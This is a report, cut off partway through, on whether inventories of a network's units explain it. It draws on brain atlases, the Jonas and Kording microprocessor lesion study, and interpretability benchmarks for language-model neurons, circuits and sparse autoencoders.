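# Does cataloguing the units of a network explain it? Evidence from brain atlases, connectomes, a microprocessor and language models

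## What counts as a catalogue and what counts as understanding

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple parts, and it is hard to see from the parts how the whole recognises a face or finishes a sentence. One response is to catalogue the parts. Neuroscientists sort brain cells into types and trace which cells connect to which. AI researchers list the internal parts of language models, the networks that produce text for today's chatbots, and briefly describe what each part seems to do. In this report, a catalogue is an inventory of a system's parts with a label or description for each. A unit is whatever the catalogue lists as one part, such as a transistor in a chip, a cell in a brain or an artificial neuron in a language model.

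Much research has rested on the hope that accurately labelling every unit in a network would let us explain nearly everything about its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, the team has turned towards nearer-term safety work. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambition as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

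Nobody has even an unlabelled list of all the parts of a human brain, but a developer can print every number in a trained language model. Whether a catalogue explains a language model therefore depends on its labels. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, grant that the full list of numbers completely describes a network and its computations, but add that nobody they know can tell from it how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point: one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but the function would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

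### What goes on the list

Brains can be divided into units at several scales. A brain region is a stretch of tissue, such as the hippocampus, that anatomists distinguish from its neighbours by position or microscopic structure. Regions contain neurons, which researchers group into cell types by gene activity, shape, electrical behaviour or connections. Neurons influence one another mostly through junctions called synapses, and a connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand. It compares the nesting of regions, circuits, neurons and synapses to that of a processor, whose adders consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors.

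Each entry in a catalogue of cell types describes a class of cells, often a very large one, so even a complete catalogue does not show what any individual cell is doing. An entry for an artificial neuron describes a single unit in a specific network. The two kinds of catalogue can therefore contain quite different amounts of information even when they look alike.

Language models can also be studied at different scales. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list several candidates: neurons, features, circuits (sets of connected units that together carry out one computation) and patterns across whole populations of units. They advise researchers to treat the choice among them as a hypothesis. Most catalogues of language models list either artificial neurons or features.

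### Inside an artificial neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's vector as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and contains the artificial neurons.

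A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector x by a weight of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a, the activation, is the neuron's single output number. A common choice of σ, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a·v to the residual stream, where v is another vector, learned in training and then the same for every input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also describes this contribution as the activation times one fixed vector.

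Some small numbers may help. Let x be (2, 1, 0), let w be (1, −1, 3) and let b be zero. The weighted sum is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the activation is 1. If v is (0.5, 0, −2), the neuron adds exactly that vector to the stream. Change the middle input from 1 to 5 and the sum becomes −3, the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. The whole MLP does this with thousands of neurons at once and sums their contributions:

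y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls w the key vector and v the value vector. Many current models use a gated variant, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through σ and multiplies the result by the other. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) counts this product as the neuron's activation. The product can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a negative multiple of v.

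A description of a neuron therefore has to cover both what makes it active, which depends on w, and how it affects the rest of the network when it is active, which depends on v and on how later layers use the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate kinds of explanation. A researcher who labels a neuron by collecting the texts on which it is most active has described what activates it, but not its effect on the network.

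### Units with several meanings

Even that half often goes badly, for example when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The word "seemingly" matters because, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and responses that look unrelated may turn out to share something.

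The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activity, where a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of their joint activity. A concept's reading is the projection of the activity onto its direction, with negative values set to zero. If one concept is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two projections are −0.5, which count as zero, so the two neurons can represent any one of the three concepts without error. If two concepts are present, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts rarely occur together, and most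 concepts are absent from most texts. Both neurons are polysemantic because each contributes to at least two of the three directions.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is a proposed cause of it, and either can be in doubt without the other. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains one of four equally common concepts, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks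 Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image models that made the idea famous.

Researchers who accepted the hypothesis went looking for the directions. A feature is a direction in a network's activity that a researcher takes to stand for one concept, and the usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activity vector x, Bricken and colleagues write the sum as

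x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes the f's from x with a layer of weighted sums followed by ReLU. In simplified form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where x̂ is the rewritten vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the f's to zero on any given input, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Without the second term a large dictionary could reproduce x in endless ways, most of them meaningless to a reader.

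The researcher chooses λ and, unusually for an inventory, the number of entries, m. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They leave open whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Researchers are again disputing whether neurons or features make the better unit, after some years in which most favoured features.

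### Three levels of a cash register

An accurate label can also be the wrong kind of answer. Jonas and Kording separate three levels of analysis, a scheme they credit to the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Marr illustrated it with a cash register.

An explanation at the computational level covers what problem a device solves and why it solves that problem. A cash register, for example, adds prices. Addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles of goods cost the same separately as together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Multiplication would fail because a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

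The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes to get from prices to a total. The device might store amounts as decimal digits, add them column by column from the right, and carry one whenever a column passes nine. A register that worked in binary would reach the same totals by different steps. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which could be toothed wheels and levers or transistors.

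These levels constrain one another only loosely, so a person can know one thoroughly without knowing the next. A list of wheels and levers describes the implementation. An entry such as "moves the tens wheel on by one when the units wheel passes nine" starts to describe the algorithm, but no entry for a wheel will explain why shops use addition.

### Four tests

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. A mechanism here means parts, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. This definition is sensible, but it combines several abilities, and a catalogue might provide some without the others. At least four of these abilities are worth testing separately.

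**Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** A shopkeeper who has never opened the cash register can predict that 3.75 and 4.50 will make 8.25. A catalogue of the register's parts therefore deserves credit only for what it adds to the predictions of somebody who has watched the machine from outside. A description of a unit may predict when that unit will be active but be of little help in predicting what the whole system will do.

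**Predicting the effect of an intervention.** Researchers intervene on a network by switching a unit off (ablation) or by driving it artificially (steering). Suppose a mechanic labels the register's parts by watching them move. Two levers move every time the units wheel passes nine, so they get the same label, but one advances the tens wheel and the other rings a bell. If the first is removed, 7 + 5 comes to 2, although 3 + 4 still comes to 7. If the second is removed, every total is still correct. The mechanic can use the catalogue to predict exactly when both levers will move, but not how the effects of removing them will differ.

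Much of what researchers know about language models may amount to a catalogue. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a "rich catalogue" of information present in the activity of language models, and warn that care is needed in drawing conclusions from its presence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of activity in a layer accompanies refusals, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. To claim that changing the activity changes refusals, researchers have to test it by experiment. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions tested, and other mechanisms may fit it equally well.

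**Repairing or replacing a part.** Jonas and Kording take from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik the idea that understanding a device means being able to fix it when it breaks. Some repairs require little understanding. With part numbers and a box of spares, a technician can swap a worn wheel for an identical one without knowing anything about carrying. Jonas and Kording also describe a stricter version, in which someone must describe a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them exactly enough to design a synthetic substitute that works. An electronic counter replacing the units wheel would have to send a carry signal at the right moment, so its designer would have to know when that is. Tigges and colleagues try something comparable on a language model when they replace a neuron's real activity with activity simulated from its written description.

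One kind of understanding is being able to state a system's procedure in a form shorter than the system. A mechanical register with four columns can hold 10,000 different amounts, which makes a hundred million possible pairs to add. The rule "Add each column from the right and carry one when it passes nine" covers them all. The same rule covers a register with forty columns, though a wheel-by-wheel catalogue of that register would be ten times as long as one for the four-column register. Somebody who knows only the rule can predict totals very well but can't repair the machine.

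Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far at least, compactness is necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding. It is surely not sufficient, since a file-compression program can shrink a network's weights without helping anyone understand the network. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a way to accept both points. On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how things in it relate that supports prediction. Compression follows because people don't need to store separately what they can predict.

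A catalogue can fail this test simply because the system it describes is hard to compress, which is less of a problem for the other three tests. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position, despite centuries of instructional books. They expect systems with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress than a good Go player, because most of what such systems know comes from a world full of particulars.

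## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can check a catalogue against the known workings of a machine that people designed, which they cannot do for a brain or a language model. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed a school mathematics teacher's advice to try a method first on a problem whose solution is known. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year and seemed to be getting less clear. The test problem was an old, broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, comparable with the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway. The essay imagines how biologists would repair the radio if all they knew was that it was supposed to play music.

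They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the contents into families by shape and colour. They would then remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and study the ones that stopped playing. Somebody would find that the music depends on a long extendable rod and name it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find a graphite object that seemed essential instead, and show that a radio can play without the rod. The two camps would argue until a third researcher found a switch that determines which object the radio needs. (The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, so both camps were right about their own radios.)

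In Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists eventually catalogue every part of a radio, every connection and the effect of removing each part. This catalogue is enough to repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. But it doesn't help them find a component that is out of tune, since a badly tuned component looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one. Lazebnik expects a trained repairman to succeed where the biologists fail, and attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor.

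However, a circuit diagram is itself a catalogue of parts and connections, so the essay is a weaker case against inventories than its reputation suggests. It criticises inventories that omit functional properties, such as a capacitor's capacitance, while recording details like its colour.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) moves the story to a computer, which neuroscientists study with voltage recordings, a heat camera, fine electrodes and hammer blows. By comparing 25 working computers with 25 whose disk controllers are broken, they learn to diagnose that fault in other machines. They still can't build anything that does what the computer does, which is Brown's standard for knowing how it works. Both tales are fiction, so their findings are invented, but Jonas and Kording ran the analyses on a real design.

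### A chip in place of a brain

They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari Video Computer System. A project called Visual6502 had removed the chip's packaging with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the circuitry to produce a netlist, a complete list of what connects to what. The netlist covered 3,510 transistors. The project inferred another 1,018 auxiliary transistors, which the images did not capture, from the layout of the circuits. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. Since these switches behave predictably, a simulator built from the netlist can calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run commercial video games.

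Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing and recorded every transistor perfectly throughout. No neuroscientist has a comparable recording from an animal.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also sets out beforehand what a good explanation of the chip would contain. The processor reads an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that enable some parts of the chip and disable others. For an addition, the signals connect two registers, each storing one byte, to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds their contents. The chip stores the result, perhaps writes it back to memory, and reads the next instruction. Each part can be explained in turn, from the adders in the arithmetic logic unit down to the single transistor.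 Electrical engineering students learn all this without seeing a list of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm that Jonas and Kording had earlier written for connectomes grouped the transistors around three registers into "types" according to what they connect to and over what distance. Some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that hold a stored value in step with the clock, two contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The groups roughly correspond to different jobs. A biologist who took them for different kinds of component would be mistaken, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. This analysis probably came closest of all to a useful catalogue, but nothing in it indicated that the chip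 fetches and decodes instructions.

### Lesions and the missing carry

Jonas and Kording next lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing it permanently on. They tested each lesion on three games and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame. 1,565 of the lesions made no difference, and 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves 385 of the 3,510 transistors that mattered to some games and not to others. The published breakdown is 200 that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, which makes 386, so one of the counts must be off by one.

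The 186 transistors that are each necessary for only one of the three games are not specialised for that game. The chip's transistors form adders and other general-purpose parts that any program can use, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found 186 cells that were each necessary for only one of three behaviours might well conclude that each cell was specialised for that behaviour.

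A small adder can produce the illusion. Suppose it adds two-digit binary numbers, from 0 to 3 (00, 01, 10, 11), and has room for a third digit in the result. In the units column, 1 + 1 makes 0 and carries 1 into the twos column. If a lesion holds the wire for that carry at 0, adding 1 and 2 (01 + 10) still gives 3 (11), because the units column has nothing to carry. Adding 1 and 1 (01 + 01) gives 0 (00) instead of 2 (10). The damaged adder fails whenever both numbers are odd, which happens in four of the sixteen possible pairs, and its answer is then 2 too small.

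Suppose the wire that carries a 1 out of the lowest bit in addition is cut. Suppose also that Space Invaders never adds two odd numbers before its first frame, while Donkey Kong does so once, to calculate the address of its next instruction. Space Invaders would start and Donkey Kong would crash, so the catalogue would list the carry wire as necessary only for Donkey Kong.

That entry is a correct record of the experiment, and anyone who repeats the lesion with the same two games will get the same result. But it doesn't predict what the lesion would do to a third game, or to Space Invaders after a programmer has moved one alien from an even position to an odd one. The description "carries 1 from the units to the twos" would let someone predict both, if they also knew what sums the program performs. Jonas and Kording conclude that the lesions would have meant more if they had been able to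 make the chip do the same calculation at every step, but neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use one computation at a time.

### Recordings from the chip

In the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and examined its activity. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", the counterpart of a nerve cell's brief electrical pulse. They then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as neuroscientists have for decades plotted the spike rates of single cells against a property of the outside world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single preferred level and others with more complicated curves. None of the five examples they show directly helps set a pixel's brightness. The most likely reason for the tuning is that the picture and the chip's calculations both change between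 stages of the game. A label such as "responds to medium brightness" would have passed a test on new data from the same game but would not have helped explain the chip.

Groups of transistors misled in a different way. In a sample of 64, most pairs had hardly any correlation, which invites the conclusion that transistors act independently. Under independence, though, large numbers of them would switch on together far less often than they did. Weak correlations add up. If 64 units each have variance v and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total activity is

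64v(1 + 63ρ)

That is more than four times what independent units would produce, even though ρ is only 0.05. Recordings from real neurons also combine weak correlations between pairs with strong collective activity, and some neuroscientists hope to use this pattern to learn how the cells interact. On the chip, very simple interactions were enough to produce it.

Brain scanners and electrodes often pick up the summed activity of a whole region, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the transistor switching over patches of the chip. The averages looked much like brain recordings. Different patches had their own rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some researchers take as a sign that the brain hovers near a critical point between order and disorder. There is no reason to believe that the 6502 is near such a point, and its rhythms are by-products of its calculations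 that carry little information about where signals go.

The same regional averages were also tested for Granger causality. Activity X "Granger-causes" activity Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects results) and that the decoder affects the status bits. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. A researcher without the chip's design could not have told which findings were correct.

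Last, Jonas and Kording analysed all 3,510 transistors at once using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each transistor's activity as a sum of a few shared time courses with no negative amounts. They used six of these components because six gave the most interpretable result. One component followed the processor's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found these important signals unaided, but to identify them Jonas and Kording had to compare the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Even with the components identified, the analysis showed only that the processor has a clock and uses memory.

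### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording argue that methods that fail on a simple processor are unlikely to succeed on a brain, which is far larger and noisier. This argument holds only if the chip is an easier case of the same kind of problem. In the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist denies that it is.

Engineers deliberately build computers in separate layers, so that people who design transistors need not think about video games and a program should run the same way on different hardware. One would therefore not expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen. Brains have no such separation. Development and learning adjust their connections gradually while the whole animal has to keep functioning, and each change depends on how the whole system performs in its surroundings. Training an artificial network is similar, since it adjusts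 every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the overall error. According to the essay, this kind of adjustment ties individual units more closely to things in the world, which would explain the human neurons that respond to a particular celebrity and the many readable units in language models.

This argument gives good reason to expect unit labels to carry more information in a brain than in a chip. But it gives no way of telling which labels are right, and the brightness-tuned transistors also looked readable. The essay grants that no one has yet explained brains or language models the way people can explain how a key starts an engine. Jonas and Kording accept that one should be wary of generalising from processors, but reply that brains also have modules, oscillations and a few connections that matter more than the rest.

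Another complaint is that the analyses were crude. Jonas and Kording call their own use of them naive and suggest that better methods might exploit features such as nonlinear relations or the hierarchy of parts within parts. But graduate students learn these same techniques, and much of what neuroscientists believe about brain areas is based on them. A more serious weakness is that the chip did little more than start up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play a game and lacked the hardware for a joystick. Few neuroscientists would try to learn about an animal from ten seconds in which it reacts to nothing. "Necessary for Donkey Kong" therefore means only necessary for drawing the game's first frame.

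*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an essay on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, identifies a technique that the experiment left out. Neuroscientists can artificially activate small groups of cells and observe the effects. On the chip, a researcher could set a transistor's inputs and read its output, do the same with a few connected transistors to identify the standard logic gates, and work up to an adder. This would probably work. An adder for one column has three inputs, the two digits and the incoming carry, so eight trials would cover every case. Even a module that adds two bytes and a carry has only 131,072 possible inputs, few enough for a simulator to test them all. But the researcher has to know where the module begins and ends, and NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows whether the brain has such modules. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if they had known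 processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

The netlist also deserves more credit than the experiment's reputation suggests. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could not have simulated the chip without it. With this catalogue and the rule for how one transistor behaves, anyone with a computer can predict what the chip will do with a new program or after any lesion. Both kinds of prediction are among the things one could reasonably demand of an explanation. But the netlist doesn't provide a short account of the chip in terms of instructions and registers, and none of the analyses extracted one from it.

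### Artificial networks as test subjects

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, offers a more exact condition for a fair test. The test system must satisfy the method's assumptions, but it need not work like a brain. Artificial networks satisfy these assumptions more often than a processor does, because their units, like neurons, take weighted sums of many inputs, work in parallel and acquire their connections through learning. As with the chip, a researcher can record and alter any part of them.

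Nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task, and Lindsay considers this an advantage when testing a method. A scientist who already knows the answer can drift towards it and credit the method with finding it. Systems with tidy answers also favour methods that find tidy answers, though most of the procedures a network could learn may not be tidy. Lindsay proposes a cycle in which researchers use the method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, predict the result of a new experiment from that hypothesis, and then run the experiment. In a brain, the best experiment is often impossible, and a scientist whose explanation falls short can blame an unrecorded region. Researchers can't use that excuse with an artificial network, because they can record every unit.

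The proposal included no new experiment but drew on earlier results. Several groups had tested whether sharply tuned units are important to a network's performance. They found that tuning was much less important than its prominence in neuroscience suggests, and in some cases networks with more sharply tuned units performed worse. These results weaken the case for any catalogue that lists only what each unit responds to best.

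Interpretability researchers have mostly built networks whose workings they know in advance. A program called Tracr translates a short algorithm, written in a special language, directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. These weights look nothing like those that training produces, so a successor, InterpBench, trains a network to carry out the same algorithm. During training, the researchers swap a component's activity for the activity it has on another input, and they reward the network if its output changes as the algorithm's would. They also penalise any influence from components that the algorithm doesn't use. This produces a network with ordinary-looking weights and a circuit whose parts have known functions.

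*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used this technique to plant a circuit for a well-studied task. The network has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave something to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each method scores every connection in the network for importance. The benchmark then measures how often a connection in the planted circuit scores higher than one outside it, so a perfect method would get 1 and guessing would get about 0.5. The best method got 0.81, while random scores got 0.44.

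Surprisingly, the most literal method came last, scoring 0.28, below random guessing. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time and measures the exact effect on the output. It is the closest relative of the single-transistor lesion, and the faster methods are approximations to it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time need not predict the effect of removing many together. The same method did best on the same task in GPT-2, an older language model, but no answer key exists for that model and the score measures something else.

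That other score, called faithfulness, is what researchers use on natural networks. Let m be the margin by which a network prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C within a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the margin when the researchers replace every signal outside the circuit, and m(∅) is the margin when they replace everything. If the whole network has a margin of 4, the emptied one 0 and the circuit 3, then f is 0.75. A high value means that the circuit, kept by itself, does most of what the network does.

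Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They took ten planted circuits and four that people had worked out by hand in trained models, and made altered copies of each by swapping some components for others, keeping the size the same. For each pair, they compared the faithfulness ranking with how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, which is the usual procedure, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they replaced the signals with zeros, the ranking was sometimes wrong more than half the time. On one planted task, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered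 copy, and it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

The adder shows how this can happen. If everything outside the twos column is set to zero, that column always receives a carry of 0, so a defective column that ignores carries scores exactly as well as a sound one. Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automated methods found in trained models. The usual procedure chose the better circuit in most pairs, but the worse one in 13% to 24%. The test they used to decide which circuit was better also measures behaviour with outside signals replaced, so a circuit could pass it and still differ from the mechanism the model uses.

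Cataloguing a circuit means finding its parts and saying what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave the second task to AI agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. Their benchmark has 84 small planted circuits with 163 labelled components in total. In one circuit, an early component marks each token that is the letter x, and a later one averages the marks to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are x. The agent starts with a list of the circuit's components and a few inputs and outputs. It examines each component, proposes a role, tests it by changing the component's activity, and tries again if the test fails.

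Agents using the best of four language models chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of components, while giving the most common role every time would score 44%. They described the task of the whole circuit correctly in up to 83% of cases, but they could also work out the task from the sample inputs and outputs, so it is hard to credit this score to their analysis of components. Their written descriptions of single components, which are the closest thing to catalogue entries, did worst, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started from sensible guesses and went wrong later, when designing or running the tests. Developers have released more capable models since, so the scores may already be out of date. The circuits also had only about two components each, which makes them far simpler than anything in a large model.

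Mueller and colleagues also looked for a carry signal in language models, where nobody had deliberately built one in. They hypothesized that a model adds two-digit numbers by the method taught in school, and tried to find the part of its activity that holds the carried 1. For example, while the model adds 17 and 25, which requires a carry from the units column, the researchers replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which requires no carry. If they have found the right signal, the model should output 32 instead of 42.

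In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best method, which uses the hypothesis to learn a direction for the carry, got the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. Picking from the raw numbers in the model's activity gave 58%, and picking from the features of a sparse autoencoder gave 55%. All three methods exceeded 90% for a different variable, the answer to a multiple-choice science question. The features were therefore no better than the raw numbers they were supposed to improve on. The figures for the carry may be low because the methods missed it or because the model adds without one, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of trained models have an objective ground truth.

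Later entrants to the same benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped find circuits, and that nonlinear translations between activity and concepts helped substantially in finding variables. The gain in finding variables needs some caution, because a flexible enough translation can do part of the calculation itself.

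### Planted features

Sparse autoencoders allow an especially clean test because their assumptions are explicit. A researcher can generate artificial activity that meets them, by summing a few directions from a large dictionary, and check whether the autoencoder recovers those directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They configured four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct number active, which nobody knows for a real model. In the easier version of the test, all the features were equally common. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the planted features. The other three accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the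 activity, which a researcher would normally consider a fairly good reconstruction, but they found almost none of the features. One of these three learned close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions. In the second version, some features were common and most were rare, as in real text. TopK then recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. The autoencoders still accounted for 71% of the variation.

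An autoencoder can therefore rebuild the activity well from the wrong parts, yet good reconstruction is one of the main reasons researchers trust a dictionary from a real model. Korznikov and colleagues then tested the other reasons on two trained language models. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important components at random values or kept them close to random. The restricted versions did nearly as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts a feature's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. Some of the restrictions were mild, though. In one version, directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right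 angles to the start, which leaves a fair amount of room for learning. The comparison is good evidence that good scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found the right parts, but weaker evidence that autoencoders learn nothing.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They scored each dictionary entry on how well its activity tracks its best-matching planted feature, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The highest-scoring kind of autoencoder reached about 0.88 but was poor at reconstruction, and the kind that reconstructed best was poor at matching features.

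The score of 0.88 is compatible with a recovery rate of 7–9% because the two figures measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over the entries in the dictionary, so their score measures how accurate those entries are, while the recovery rate is an average over everything the dictionary ought to contain. Their dictionaries had 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, so at least three-quarters of the features could not have an entry of their own, however good the entries were. They chose the small size because they believed that dictionaries for real language models are also much smaller than the number of features.

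Artificial activity of this kind may lack something that real networks have, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that nobody knows how many features it should contain or how they should overlap. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work when they hold only roughly. Jonas and Kording reasoned the same way about the chip, but their argument was weaker because a processor was never meant to satisfy the assumptions of the methods they tried on it.

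The features were not especially hard to detect. Simple classifiers, each trained on labelled examples of one planted feature, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. But training such a classifier requires knowing beforehand that the feature exists.

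## Atlases of brain regions and cell types

Neuroscientists have been cataloguing the brain's cell types for more than a century, but they have no correct list to check their catalogues against, because nobody designed the types. In 1909 the German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He drew a border wherever the layering of cells in stained slices changed, and he numbered the areas. Researchers still use his numbers. The team that sampled the whole human brain for a 2023 atlas labelled many of its pieces of cortex with them.

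A Brodmann area contains many kinds of cell, which researchers now distinguish mainly by gene activity. Nearly all brain cells have the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them at any time and makes RNA copies of those. Instruments that measure the RNA in individual cells let researchers sort millions of cells by which genes are active.

### How researchers take a census

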